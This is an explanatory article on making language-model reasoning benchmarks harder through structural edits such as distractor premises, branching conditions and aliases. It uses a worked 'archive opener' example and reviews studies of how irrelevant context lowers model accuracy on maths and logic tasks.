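# Making benchmark questions harder by changing the reasoning they require: distractor premises, branching conditions and aliases

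## What makes an edit structural rather than a rewording?

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which researchers use to compare models and track progress. Each entry, called an item, consists of a background text, one or more questions about it, and the reference answers a grader uses to mark the model's replies. In a reasoning benchmark, the reference answers should follow from the text, so that the model has to work them out.

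Makers of these benchmarks often edit existing items to make them harder, which they call hardening. An edit is structural if it changes what a solver must work out to answer correctly. Many edits that look like hardening change only the wording, length or scoring. Accuracy may fall after either kind of edit, so a drop alone does not show which kind caused it.

### Saturation and shortcuts

Researchers usually harden a benchmark because it is saturated, meaning that the best models' scores are too high or too close together to distinguish the models. BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 reasoning tasks that was a standard test for years, became saturated when leading models passed 90% accuracy. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) replaced each task with a harder counterpart.

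The same has happened to logic benchmarks. In *HyperLogic*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, all frontier models, on 200 examples from each of seven existing logic benchmarks. The table gives the percentage each model got right and the spread between best and worst. The last row is HyperLogic-Base, a set of 195 Chinese items that the same team produced with an automated hardening pipeline.

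| Benchmark | Spread | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-LogiEval | 12.0 | 81.0 | 69.0 | 79.5 |
| LogicBench | 9.5 | 87.0 | 77.5 | 81.0 |
| DivLogicEval | 3.0 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 77.5 |
| ZebraLogic | 1.5 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| FOLIO | 1.5 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 86.0 |
| SATBench | 1.0 | 97.5 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| TruthQuest | 0.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| HyperLogic-Base | 32.0 | 77.6 | 51.8 | 45.6 |

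On five of the seven older benchmarks, the three models score within three points of each other. With 200 examples, a score near 85% has a sampling error of about 2.5 points, so gaps this small are weak evidence of a real difference. Only three of the five benchmarks are near the ceiling. On the other two, FOLIO and DivLogicEval, the models score around 80 to 85%. Faulty reference answers may partly explain the FOLIO scores, since Zhang and colleagues cite an audit that found 42.5% of its formalizations (translations of its text into logic) incorrect.

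The last row is scored more strictly than the others. An item in HyperLogic-Base has 4.7 questions on average, and the table reports item accuracy, the share of items in which a model answers every question correctly. A model that gets each of five questions right 90% of the time, independently, gets all five right only 59% of the time. By sub-question accuracy, the share of single questions answered correctly, the gap between the best and worst of the same three models is about 25 points instead of 32, so the stricter scoring explains some of the gap but not most of it.

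A high score can also come from a shortcut, a way to reach the reference answer without the reasoning the item is meant to test. Kazemi and colleagues describe a simple example from BIG-Bench Hard, in a task where the model reads the text commands that draw a figure and has to name the shape. Whenever the text contains three "L" commands, each of which draws a straight line, the answer is "triangle", so a model can answer correctly by counting Ls without doing any geometry.

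Other shortcuts are less specific to one task. A solver may match keywords, picking whichever name or option shares the most words with the question. It may use one sentence of the text and ignore the rest. Or it may recognise a well-known puzzle and recall the solution. Changing names and numbers does little to prevent this last shortcut, at least in people. Sommer and Arendasy (2025), in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, review studies of people who take the same kind of ability test twice. Scores rise by roughly 0.4 of a standard deviation when the second test is identical, and often by almost as much when it differs only in surface features.

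### A small item and its worlds

To say what an edit changes, one needs a way to describe an item apart from its wording. The following item is small enough to solve by hand:

> Exactly one of Ana, Ben and Cara opened the archive at 9 pm. That person was in the building at 9 pm and had a pass that counted as valid that evening. A pass counts as valid if and only if the day's log shows it as active or renewed. The log shows Ana's and Cara's passes as active and Ben's as lapsed. At 9 pm Ana and Ben were in the building and Cara was not. Who opened the archive?

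The first sentence leaves three candidates. Ben's pass had lapsed, so Ben drops out. Cara had a valid pass but was not in the building. That leaves Ana. (The "only if" is doing some work here. Without it, a lapsed pass might still count on some ground the text does not mention, and Ben would stay in.)

A world is one complete assignment of values to everything the item leaves open, consistent with all its rules. This item leaves open only who opened the archive, and its only world is "the opener was Ana". The candidate space is the set of all worlds the item allows. It is closed when the text specifies all the possible values, as the first sentence does by naming everyone who could have opened the archive. If that sentence read "somebody opened the archive", the candidates would include people the text never mentions, such as a caretaker, and nobody could list all the possibilities.

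Now suppose the text gave no information about where Cara was. Three worlds would then fit the rules: Ana opened the archive while Cara was in the building, Ana opened it while Cara was elsewhere, or Cara was in the building and opened it herself. There are only two possible openers across these worlds, so a question about "how many possibilities" there are has to specify whether it means worlds or openers.

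A text entails a conclusion *φ* when *φ*(*w*) is true for every world *w* in the candidate space *M*, the set of worlds the text allows. The conclusion is possible when *φ*(*w*) is true for at least one *w* in *M*. The original item entails that Ana opened the archive. The version without Cara's whereabouts makes this possible but does not entail it, because it allows a world in which Cara opened the archive.

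A logic solver can carry out these checks. It is a program that takes a list of open quantities, the values each may have, and the rules, and then searches for assignments that satisfy every rule. (The word "solver" alone means whoever answers the item, human or model.) To check whether the archive text entails that Ana was the opener, one gives the program all the rules plus the denial, "Ana was not the opener". The search finds no world, so the conclusion follows. A text that contradicts itself has no worlds, so it would pass this check for any conclusion. Zhang and colleagues therefore count a conclusion as necessary only if at least one world exists. Their logic solvers can also list all the cases, count them, or decide whether a value is the same in every world.

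This gives a fairly exact sense in which two texts can be the same item. Here is the archive item again in other words:

> One of Ana, Ben and Cara unlocked the records room at 21:00. That person was on the premises at the time and held a pass good for the evening. A pass is good if the daily register marks it as live or extended, and not otherwise. Ana's and Cara's passes were listed in the register as live, and Ben's as expired. At 21:00, Ana and Ben were on the premises and Cara was away. Who unlocked the records room?

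Most of the content words are new, but the open quantity, its three values and the rules are unchanged, so a logic solver would receive the same input with different labels and return the same single world. A solver that had been searching for the word "active" might become less accurate, but the edit would still be a rewording. Adding two paragraphs about the history of the building would also count as a rewording, because they would make the text longer without changing the worlds.

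### The three-part test

*LLMEval-Logic* (May 2026) is an earlier Chinese logic benchmark that also used language-model agents to harden student-written items. Its edits must change the candidate space, the operation the question requires, or the reasoning path to the answer. The planning agent's prompt similarly requires distractors (misleading evidence), aliases (second names for the same entity) and branching conditions to "genuinely change the solution space or reasoning path, not serve as decoration". It also warns against producing hard cases by adding questions or lengthening the background. These instructions are weak evidence of what the agent wrote, so the finished items need checking.

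A change in the candidate space is the easiest to check because a logic solver can list the possible worlds before and after the edit, so no one has to judge how hard the new version feels. In the archive item, removing the information about Cara increases the number of possible worlds from one to three.

The required operation is what the solver has to do with the worlds: find one in which a statement is true, show that the statement is true in all of them, list them, or count them. An editor can change the operation by editing only the question. Whether this makes a difference depends on the candidate space. In the original archive item, "Who could have opened it?", "Who must have opened it?" and "List every possible opener" all have the answer Ana, because with only one world, anything possible is also necessary. Swapping these questions is little more than a rewording. In the three-world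 version, the answers differ: Cara could have opened the archive, no particular person must have, and the list of possible openers has two names.

One item in *LLMEval-Logic* depends on the difference between "possible" and "necessary". Its premises have the form "if A, then B" and "B is true", and the question is whether it is possible to conclude that A is false. The reference answer is yes, since A can be false while both premises hold. All 14 models tested got it wrong by answering that the conclusion does not follow, and GPT-5.4 Pro did so after writing out the case in which A is false. *LLMEval-Logic* treats this as a failure to distinguish the two concepts, which seems too harsh. In English translation, at least, the question reads most naturally as being about what follows from the premises, and "no" is the correct answer to that. An edit that changes the required operation only works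 if the wording makes clear what that operation is.

A change in the reasoning path is the hardest of the three to verify. Suppose we replace the archive item's statement that Cara was out of the building with a statement that she was on a ferry at sea from 8 pm until 10 pm. The question is the same and the opener is still Ana, but a careful solver must now infer Cara's absence from the ferry. A logic solver returns "Ana" for both versions, so comparing its answers doesn't reveal the extra step. A model may also skip that step. Ana is the only person described as both being in the building and having an active pass, so a model that looks for the name with two favourable mentions arrives at Ana without considering Cara, as it could have done with the original.

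Showing that an edit changed the *required* reasoning is hard, partly because most conclusions have more than one valid derivation, and the claim must hold for all of them, including shortcuts. The encoding of the rules can show that a new step is available, but showing that solvers need that step takes further argument or an experiment.

*LLMEval-Logic* words this part of the test in two ways that are not equivalent. In one place the edit must change the reasoning path, and in another it must "suppress lexical shortcuts", meaning shortcuts that rely on matching words. Replacing "active" with "live" in the log while the rule still says "active" could suppress a word match, but a reader who knows that the two words mean the same would reason exactly as before. Such an edit might therefore pass as structural under the second wording. Requiring a changed reasoning path excludes it and is the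 better standard, though it is harder to apply.

### Radicals and incidentals

Educational testing drew the same distinction earlier, in work on automatic item generation. There, a program produces large numbers of test questions from templates, so the designer has to know which parts of a template can vary freely. Irvine and Kyllonen (2002) edited an early volume on the subject, and Irvine's terms for the two kinds of feature are still in use. Radicals are the structural features that drive an item's difficulty, and incidentals are surface features that should not significantly affect it.

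*Automatic Item Generation Measurement Models Respecting the Stochastic Sampling Space* (Jahn, Jendryczko and Nussbeck, 2026) illustrates radicals and incidentals with a memory test in which people memorise lists of numbers. The number of digits is a radical, because 135, 957 and 641 are harder to remember than 46, 73 and 91. The particular numbers are incidentals. Even in this simple case, the designer may have to exclude numbers like 222, which are too easy to remember.

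Susan Embretson bases radicals on theories of how people solve the items. The main example in Embretson's *Measuring Human Intelligence with Artificial Intelligence* is the matrix problem, a grid of figures with one missing, where the test-taker has to infer the rules that govern the rows and columns. Earlier research had traced the difficulty of these problems to the number of rules and how abstract they are, so Embretson's generator starts from an "item structure", a blueprint that fixes the sources of complexity, and fills it with randomly selected shapes. For verbal items, Embretson proposes using a logical representation or a deep-level meaning as the blueprint, which different vocabulary and syntax can then express. The two versions of the archive item express the same blueprint in different words. Testers call such pairs "isomorphs" and use "variants" for items that differ in their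 radicals.

According to Sommer and Arendasy, in most studies that follow Embretson's approach, the difficulty predicted from the radicals correlates with measured difficulty at 0.70 to 0.90. Radicals therefore account for about half to four-fifths of the variation in measured difficulty, which is a good result by the standards of the field.

The evidence mostly suggests that changing incidentals doesn't affect difficulty, but there are exceptions. Chen, Zilles and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of discrete and continuous parameter variation on difficulty*, analysed students' results on more than 300 question generators from four university courses, and in most cases the choice of parameters had no significant effect on difficulty. However, Jahn and colleagues report an earlier study of a figure-memory test, with items scored from 0 to 20, in which two random arrangements at the same level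 of the radical could differ by 0.74 points on the easiest items and 1.11 points on those of medium difficulty. Stoffel, Raymond and colleagues (2014), in *Editorial Changes and Item Performance*, describe earlier research on text and formatting changes as mixed, and note that testers generally accept that an item's difficulty should be measured again after any change. All of this evidence comes from human test-takers, and it would be rash to assume that the same surface features don't affect language models' performance.

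A feature is a radical if it affects difficulty, which researchers measure on a population of test-takers, usually with a statistical model, whereas an edit is structural if it changes what the item requires of a correct solver. Structural edits often affect difficulty, but a rewording can also make an item harder by being obscure, and a structural edit can leave accuracy unchanged if solvers find the new reasoning easy.

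Kazemi and colleagues first tried to harden a BIG-Bench Hard task, evaluating expressions such as "(not True) or False", by making the expressions much longer. One would expect the added length to make the task harder for people, but their reference model remained highly accurate however many clauses they added. They found from its answers that it was treating the expression as a line of Python code and evaluating it directly. In the version they finally adopted, the parts of an expression can be statements in words or mathematics, and the model has to establish whether these are true before it can combine them.

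## What must a distractor premise do to change the reasoning?

A distractor premise is added evidence that resembles the decisive evidence but does not determine the answer. Like the extra clauses that Kazemi and colleagues tried first, it makes an item longer, and an editor can easily write one that does nothing else. Here is the archive item with two additions in bold:

> Exactly one of Ana, Ben and Cara opened the archive at 9 pm. That person was in the building at 9 pm and had a pass that counted as valid that evening. A pass counts as valid if and only if the day's log shows it as active or renewed. **Renewals logged after 9 pm do not count for that evening.** The log shows Ana's and Cara's passes as active and Ben's as lapsed. **A later entry in the log shows that Ben's pass was renewed at 10 pm.** At 9 pm Ana and Ben were in the building and Cara was not. Who opened the archive?

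Ben's renewal is the distractor. The sentence about late renewals is its defeating rule, which gives the solver grounds to reject the distractor. Ana is still the opener, but the log now shows Ben's pass as renewed, a renewed pass counts as valid, and Ben was in the building. A solver who doesn't apply the defeating rule is left with two possible openers.

### Requirements and false forms

The planning prompt in *LLMEval-Logic* requires a distractor to share keywords, entities, times or resources with the decisive evidence, so that it looks relevant. The prompt also requires at least one question to depend on rejecting the distractor, and the rejection should be that question's main task or a core step in solving it.

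The resemblance blocks some shortcuts. A solver can no longer identify Ana by counting favourable mentions, because Ben now has two as well, one for his renewed pass and one for being in the building. But a solver who looks for someone with an "active" pass who was in the building still finds only Ana.

The same prompt lists three false forms of the edit. One is an unrelated detail about daily life, such as the building's café closing early. No condition in the archive item concerns the café, so the solver has nothing to reject.

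A distractor can also fail by becoming a new main rule. If the editor replaces the sentence about late renewals with "That evening, only a pass renewed the same day could open the archive," Ana's active pass is no longer enough, and the reference answer changes to Ben. The result may be a good item, but it contains no distractor, because the solver has to apply the new sentence rather than reject it.

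The remaining kind of false distractor is relevant to the story, but deleting it changes no question's solution space. The prompt for the agent that writes the background text also bans noise that "affects no question when deleted".

### Why deleting the distractor proves little

Taken literally, that last ban is hard to reconcile with the definition of a distractor, which is a premise that leaves the answer the same whether or not it is included. If deleting Ben's renewal changed who could have opened the archive, the renewal would be part of the evidence that determines the answer. Deleting either the renewal or the café sentence leaves the answer unchanged, so comparing answers after each deletion cannot distinguish them.

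If an item has several questions, the editor could satisfy the ban by adding one that depends on the renewal, since the ban only requires that the answer to *some* question change. The added question could be: "Suppose late renewals did count. Who could have opened the archive?" The answer is Ana or Ben with the renewal in the text, and only Ana without it. This shows that the renewal matters to the added question, but not that anyone answering the original question has to deal with it.

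Other wording in *LLMEval-Logic* suggests a looser standard. Under its background-writing prompt, each key clue should change an answer, the candidate space or an "exclusion path", the route by which a solver rules out candidates. Ben's renewal does change that route. Before the edit, the solver could exclude Ben because his pass had lapsed. Now the solver also needs a reason to disregard the renewal. However, the prompts include no procedure for checking this, and a reviewer can always say that a distractor changes the exclusion path.

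### Testing the defeating rule

A firmer test, which neither benchmark's published method includes, is to delete the defeating rule as well as the distractor. A distractor is live if removing some rule changes the answer when the distractor is present but not when it is absent.

In the archive item, there are four combinations to check:

| Ben's renewal | Late-renewal rule | Possible openers |
|---|---|---|
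| present | present | Ana |
| present | absent | Ana, Ben |
| absent | present | Ana |
| absent | absent | Ana |

With the renewal in the text, deleting the rule lets Ben back in, so the answer depends on the rule. Without the renewal, deleting the rule changes nothing, because there is no late renewal for it to exclude. The renewal is therefore live. The café sentence fails the test because adding it does not make the answer depend on any additional rule.

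In symbols, let *A*(*d*, *r*) be the set of possible answers, where *d* is 1 if the distractor is present and 0 if not, and *r* does the same for the rule. The distractor is live when

*A*(1, 1) ≠ *A*(1, 0) and *A*(0, 1) = *A*(0, 0).

Because the premise is a distractor, *A*(1, 1) = *A*(0, 1) as well. So *A*(1, 0) ≠ *A*(0, 0), which means the distractor would change the answer if the rule were absent. The single deletion in the previous section compares only *A*(1, 1) with *A*(0, 1). These are equal for every distractor, so the comparison can't show whether a distractor is live.

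Some tempting evidence also fails the test. For example, the editor could add to the original item, "A guard saw Ben at the archive door at 9 pm." This sentence shares a person, a place and a time with the decisive evidence and might well mislead a model. But no rule connects standing at the door with having a valid pass. Ben's lapsed pass excludes him whether or not the guard saw him, so a correct solver needs the same steps as before.

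The test can also miss a distractor that does affect the reasoning. If a second rule disqualified Ben's renewal on other grounds, deleting either rule alone would leave the other to exclude him, so neither would seem to matter. The editor would have to delete both rules together to see their effect.

The editor should word the defeating rule generally. "Ben's renewal did not count" would also exclude Ben, but it states what the solver should have to work out. Under the reviewer prompt in *HyperLogic*, it is a fault for the background text to state directly that a candidate is eliminated, but general rules are exempt. The text must also make clear which rule takes priority, since items whose uncertainty comes from an undefined priority are rejected under the same prompt. In the archive item, the sentence about late renewals has to work as an exception to the validity rule. If a logic solver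 receives both as separate, unconditional rules, Ben's pass is both valid, because the log shows it as renewed, and invalid, because the renewal was late, so no possible world satisfies the item.

Even a live distractor may be easy to dismiss for the wrong reason. Most people would reject Ben without reading the late-renewal rule, because a renewal at 10 pm seems unlikely to have helped anyone open a door at 9 pm. The item's literal wording allows it, since validity applies to the whole evening, but a solver relying on common sense will still get the right answer. In a better version, the log would show that Ana's pass was renewed at 6 pm and Ben's at 8:30 pm, with a rule that renewals logged after 8 pm take effect the next day. Both renewals then come before the opening, and the word "active" no longer singles out Ana among the people in the building, so the solver has to apply the cut-off.

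### Three recipes and what they guarantee

*QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generates distractors with an algorithm. Its program builds a logic problem from formal rules about properties of things, and a language model then translates the problem into English. The solver must label a conclusion true, false or unknown.

For each distractor, the program picks one of two methods at random. The first is to copy a real rule and replace one of its properties with a new one. For instance, in the rule "if a student has passed the comprehensive exam and is enrolled in the capstone course, the student is eligible to graduate", the program could replace "is enrolled in the capstone course" with "plays chess". The second is to take one property from the real rules and write a new rule connecting it with one to four new properties.

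Zheng and colleagues define a distractor rule as one that shares some properties with the premises but leaves the label of every conclusion unchanged. This can't strictly apply to every conclusion, since adding a rule makes that rule itself follow from the premises, but it makes sense for conclusions that don't mention the new properties. When the program makes a distractor by replacing one property in a copied rule, the labels of those conclusions cannot change. No other premise mentions who plays chess, so in any world that the original premises allow, we can suppose that nobody does, which makes the distractor true.

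The guarantee is less clear for the other method, because the new rules can include claims that something exists. A rule such as "some student has passed the exam and plays chess" would imply that some student has passed the exam, which may not follow from the original premises. As a further check on the conclusion in each problem, a language model translates the English text back into logic, and a theorem prover (a program that works out what follows from a set of premises) determines the label. If this label differs from the intended one, the text is regenerated. Zheng and colleagues also inspected 50 problems by hand and found no inconsistencies.

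The copied-rule distractors don't change the answer, but they can never be live. The argument about chess still works after one deletes any of the original premises, so adding the distractor cannot make an unneeded premise necessary. The problem doesn't need a defeating rule because nothing establishes the condition that would make the distractor useful. Such distractors still lower the accuracy of most models tested, so an edit can make a problem harder in practice without passing the live test. A plausible reason is that the solver has to look through more rules to find those that lead to the conclusion. When the correct label is "unknown", the solver also has to establish that no combination of rules, including the distractors, settles the matter.

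The other two recipes produce wrong answer options, not misleading premises. *TACIT Benchmark* (Medeiros, 2026) uses visual puzzles, each with one correct solution and four wrong ones. A program makes each wrong option by breaking exactly one constraint in the correct solution. In a maze, the wrong path may go through a wall, jump between layers without a portal, have a gap or end at the wrong exit. In a puzzle where the solver supplies the missing tile in a grid, the wrong tile differs from the correct one in a single attribute, such as shape or colour.

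If the constraint is a real requirement of the puzzle, an option that breaks it must be wrong, and this doesn't depend on anyone's reading of a text. But a solver may be able to reject the option without finding the broken constraint. In the tile puzzle, suppose one wrong option changes the correct tile's shape, another its colour, another its rotation and another its count. Four of the five options then have the correct shape, four have the correct colour, and so on. A solver can find the right tile by picking the most common value of each attribute, without looking at the grid.

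In *SEABED*, Rajgarhia, Shaik and colleagues (2026) test models on Southeast Asian speech, including recorded conversations of seven to twenty-three minutes. For multiple-choice questions about these conversations, they prompt a language model to make every distractor a "wrong binding of correct facts". The model lists facts the speakers mentioned, pairs them correctly for the right answer, and swaps one part of a pair for another real fact to make a distractor. In one question about how two people get a strong savoury flavour, the correct option is that the caller uses instant seasoning packets and the receiver uses fresh aromatics. A wrong option reverses these. Someone who remembers both methods but not who uses which cannot choose between the two options.

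The prompt describes several ways such an option can fail to distract. It may come from a different topic, so that it doesn't look like an answer to the question. Or general knowledge may rule it out. For example, if a question pairs three remedies with three groups of patients, and each remedy suits only one group, a solver can match them without listening. The question writer must also name a specific listening error that would lead someone to each wrong option. Naming the error is useful for distractor premises too. In the archive item, the error would be noticing Ben's renewal but missing the cut-off.

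Swapping facts does not always produce a wrong answer. If both speakers used seasoning packets at some point, the swapped option might be defensible. The prompt therefore tells the model to discard any question for which two options could both be right. It also has the model check, much as in the live test, that removing any required clue would leave at least two options undecided. But the same model writes the questions and carries out these checks. Rajgarhia and colleagues add automated checks, including one for whether the text alone gives away the answer, and leave systematic human validation to future work.

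Their prompt also tries to prevent keyword matching by requiring every distinctive word in the correct option to appear in at least three wrong ones. That may not be enough. One question asks which dinner would trigger all of a woman's aversions, and Rajgarhia and colleagues print four of its ten options:

| Option | Main dish | Dessert topping | Drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | shrimp | cheese | apple |
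| B | mushrooms | peanuts | orange |
| C | chicken | chocolate | ginger |
| G (correct) | shrimp | peanuts | orange |

Among these four options, shrimp, peanuts and orange are each the most common choice in their column, and together they make up the correct answer. Unless the other six options break this pattern, a solver could get the question right without hearing the conversation.

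## How much do distractors lower model accuracy, and why?

Most experiments on distraction use school mathematics problems, because these have one numerical answer and a program can easily edit them. These experiments provide only indirect evidence about the distractors described above, because the sentence they add usually has no defeating rule. It would therefore fail the live test, and the solver only needs to leave it out of the calculation.

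### One irrelevant sentence

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve and inserted one irrelevant sentence just before the question in each. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 school problems that need only the four arithmetic operations. In one example, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the problem asks for Jessica's age. The inserted sentence compares the age of Claire's father with Jessica's age twenty years ago, which doesn't change the answer of 24.

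The resulting benchmark, GSM-IC, has 58,052 problems because Shi and colleagues used templates to vary the inserted sentence in three ways. The sentence could be on or off the problem's topic. It could mention a stranger, or a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem. Its number could be within a factor of ten of one in the problem or its solution, or very different in size.

They tested models on 4,000 of these problems, about 40 for each original. They gave their main model, OpenAI's early code-davinci-002, one worked example with step-by-step reasoning. Its accuracy fell from 95.0% on the original problems to 72.4% on those with an inserted sentence. The table gives its accuracy by type of inserted sentence.

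| Feature of the inserted sentence | Accuracy with the feature (%) | Accuracy without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| On the problem's topic | 63.1 | 80.7 |
| Person connected to someone in the problem | 68.3 | 76.6 |
| Number of similar size | 70.2 | 74.6 |

Topic had the largest effect, though even an off-topic sentence lowered accuracy by 14 points. When a different prompt told the model to split each problem into smaller questions first, the gap for topic was 12.6 points, but the other two gaps shrank to about a point.

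Shi and colleagues also counted how many of the 100 original problems the model solved no matter which sentence they inserted. With one answer per problem, the count was below 30 for every prompting method. Taking the majority vote of 20 answers raised the best count to 45. This measure is strict, because one error in about 40 versions of a problem is enough to fail it. With voting, the best method was right on 93.4% of the edited problems. If its errors had been spread at random, it would have passed only about 7 of the 100 originals, so the errors must have been concentrated in certain problems.

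Simple changes to the prompt helped a little. Telling the model it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%, and using a worked example that contained an irrelevant sentence raised it to 76.8%.

### The No-Op clauses and their critics

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. For another set, GSM-NoOp (short for "no operation"), they added clauses that seem relevant but don't affect the answer. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but Meta's Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), both subtracted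 the five small kiwis and answered 185.

Every model they tested lost accuracy. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Model | Without the clause | With the clause | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3 | 30.0 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.6 | 18.6 | 56.0 |
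| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 |

The drop people usually quote, "up to 65%", is for Phi-3-mini. It is measured in percentage points from the model's 83.7% accuracy on the original GSM8K.

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models match patterns from their training data and do not reason formally. However, some of the clauses could reasonably affect the answer, and people tend to assume that a fact in a question is there for a purpose. One GSM-NoOp problem asks how much more ten loaves at $9 cost than ten muffins at $3, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The reference answer is $60. Both o1 models answered $39 because they compared the cost of the items left after the donation, which is a defensible reading of a badly worded question.

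Other failures are harder to excuse. In another problem, Liam buys school supplies that total $291 at the stated prices, and the question is how much he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The o1-preview model took 10% off and answered $261.90, although the question did not ask for last year's total.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested the objection with a new set of clauses, because Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released theirs. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a clause for each of 1,000 problems, and 945 were usable. With all 945 included, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then labelled each clause as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant, and judged only 117 to be irrelevant. On those 117 problems, the models' accuracy fell by between zero and two points, and none of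 the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

The difference must come mostly from the choice of clauses rather than from progress in AI, because the version of GPT-4o tested was the one current when *GSM-Symbolic* came out. With 117 problems and accuracy around 95%, the margin of error is about four points, so the result rules out a 30-point drop but not a small one.

The filter may also have removed good distractors along with ambiguous ones. One rejected clause was "though last month they were on sale for €12 each". If the question is about today's price, a careful reader should ignore last month's, so this clause is tempting but not really ambiguous. Which clauses passed also depended on the auditor. GPT-5.5 kept 12% and Claude Opus kept 36%, and their agreement was low (0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The drops in accuracy were not significant with either auditor.

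One of the clauses that passed is close to the kind of distractor a benchmark maker wants. It offers a 15% discount on purchases of 50 or more anchors, but the buyer purchases fewer, so the minimum rules out the discount. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* doesn't give separate scores for such clauses, but the small overall drops in accuracy suggest that the models mostly handled them.

In one experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to repair the failures by including eight solved versions of the same problem in the prompt, all without the clause. This made little difference to the models with the strongest original scores, though some weaker models improved a lot. The result is weak evidence against the ambiguity objection, because a reader who thinks the clause changes the problem learns nothing from examples that lack it.

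In another experiment, the eight examples in the prompt were different problems, each with a No-Op clause that its solution ignored. Llama 3 8B did no better than before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Ambiguity is a weaker explanation here, because all eight examples showed that such clauses should be ignored. But both are small models from 2024, and on GSM-IC a single example of this kind had helped.

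Other critics dispute a separate claim in *GSM-Symbolic*, that accuracy falls when only names and numbers change. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) objected to the statistical test behind this claim. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the differences are not significant under their critics' assumptions. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models and found a significant effect for only eight. It attributed part of the decline to larger numbers in the new versions, which make the arithmetic harder.

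### More distractors, and better hidden ones

To test whether adding more distractors lowers accuracy further, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, varied the number from one to fifteen while holding the length of the required reasoning fixed. Their program builds each problem in the GSM-DC benchmark as a network of quantities that depend on one another, such as the numbers of different shops on a campus. One path through the network leads to the answer, and the quantities off that path are distractors. Some distractors depend on quantities the solver needs, so the solver has to trace back from the question to see which quantities matter.

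On five-step problems in GSM-DC, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Step accuracy counts a solution as correct only if every equation is correct and uses only quantities the model has already defined. Final-answer accuracy fell less, partly because a model can reach the right answer through faulty steps. Even a guess has a one-in-five chance of being right, since all answers are remainders after division by five.

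Yang, Huang and colleagues also report that the error rate *E* grows roughly as a power of the number of distractors *m* (*E* ∝ *m*<sup>*δ*</sup>). For Grok-3-Beta, the exponent *δ* rises from about 0.11 on two-step problems to 0.49 on five-step ones, which would mean that distractors do more harm when the reasoning is longer. The larger exponent is hard to reconcile with the step accuracies, because it implies that fifteen distractors cause 3.8 times as many errors as one, whereas the error rate on five-step problems rose only from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4.

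A different approach is to make each distractor harder to spot. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, prompted GPT-3.5-turbo to add a condition to a GSM8K problem without changing the solution. Four further prompts check whether the condition adds a quantity, makes the problem harder, fits the story and avoids certain faults, such as hinting that it is irrelevant. If a check fails, the model tries again with the reason for the failure in its prompt. In one finished problem, someone buys large and small pizzas and eats them all, and the added condition gives the number of slices in a medium pizza.

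Yang, Li and colleagues tested only Llama 2 7B, which scored 62.0% on GSM8K and 40.2% on the new problems. It had scored about 56% on two earlier edited versions of GSM8K. They take the larger drop as a sign of better distractors, but the score would also drop more if some conditions had changed the correct answer. They keep the original solutions without verifying them again, and rely on the checking prompts to catch any problem whose answer has changed.

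Those checks catch some errors. In one draft, the added condition gave a girl an extra $2 from her grandparents, which changed the answer from $5 to $3, and the model rejected the draft. But in another printed example, the model's explanation discusses a serial number that isn't in the problem. Without a count of wrong reference answers, the 22-point drop is weak evidence about distraction.

### Whole documents as distractors

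Irrelevant material in ordinary use is often much longer than a sentence. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added three kinds of distractor to eleven existing benchmarks, which cover answering questions from retrieved documents, reasoning, alignment (including tests for social bias) and tool use. The first two kinds, a random document and a random chat history, have nothing to do with the question. The third, a "hard negative", is a text that a language model wrote for that particular question to look relevant without helping to answer it.

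The seven models tested are all reasoning models, mostly from 2025. The table shows each model's average score on the clean benchmarks and how much of that score it lost with each kind of distractor.

| Model | Clean average | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | −9.0% | −19.6% | −38.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | −25.3% | −17.9% | −34.2% |
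| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | −15.1% | −23.8% | −30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | −7.6% | −19.3% | −35.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 58.8 | −15.2% | −16.1% | −40.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | −22.6% | −20.4% | −43.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | −64.2% | −29.2% | −80.6% |

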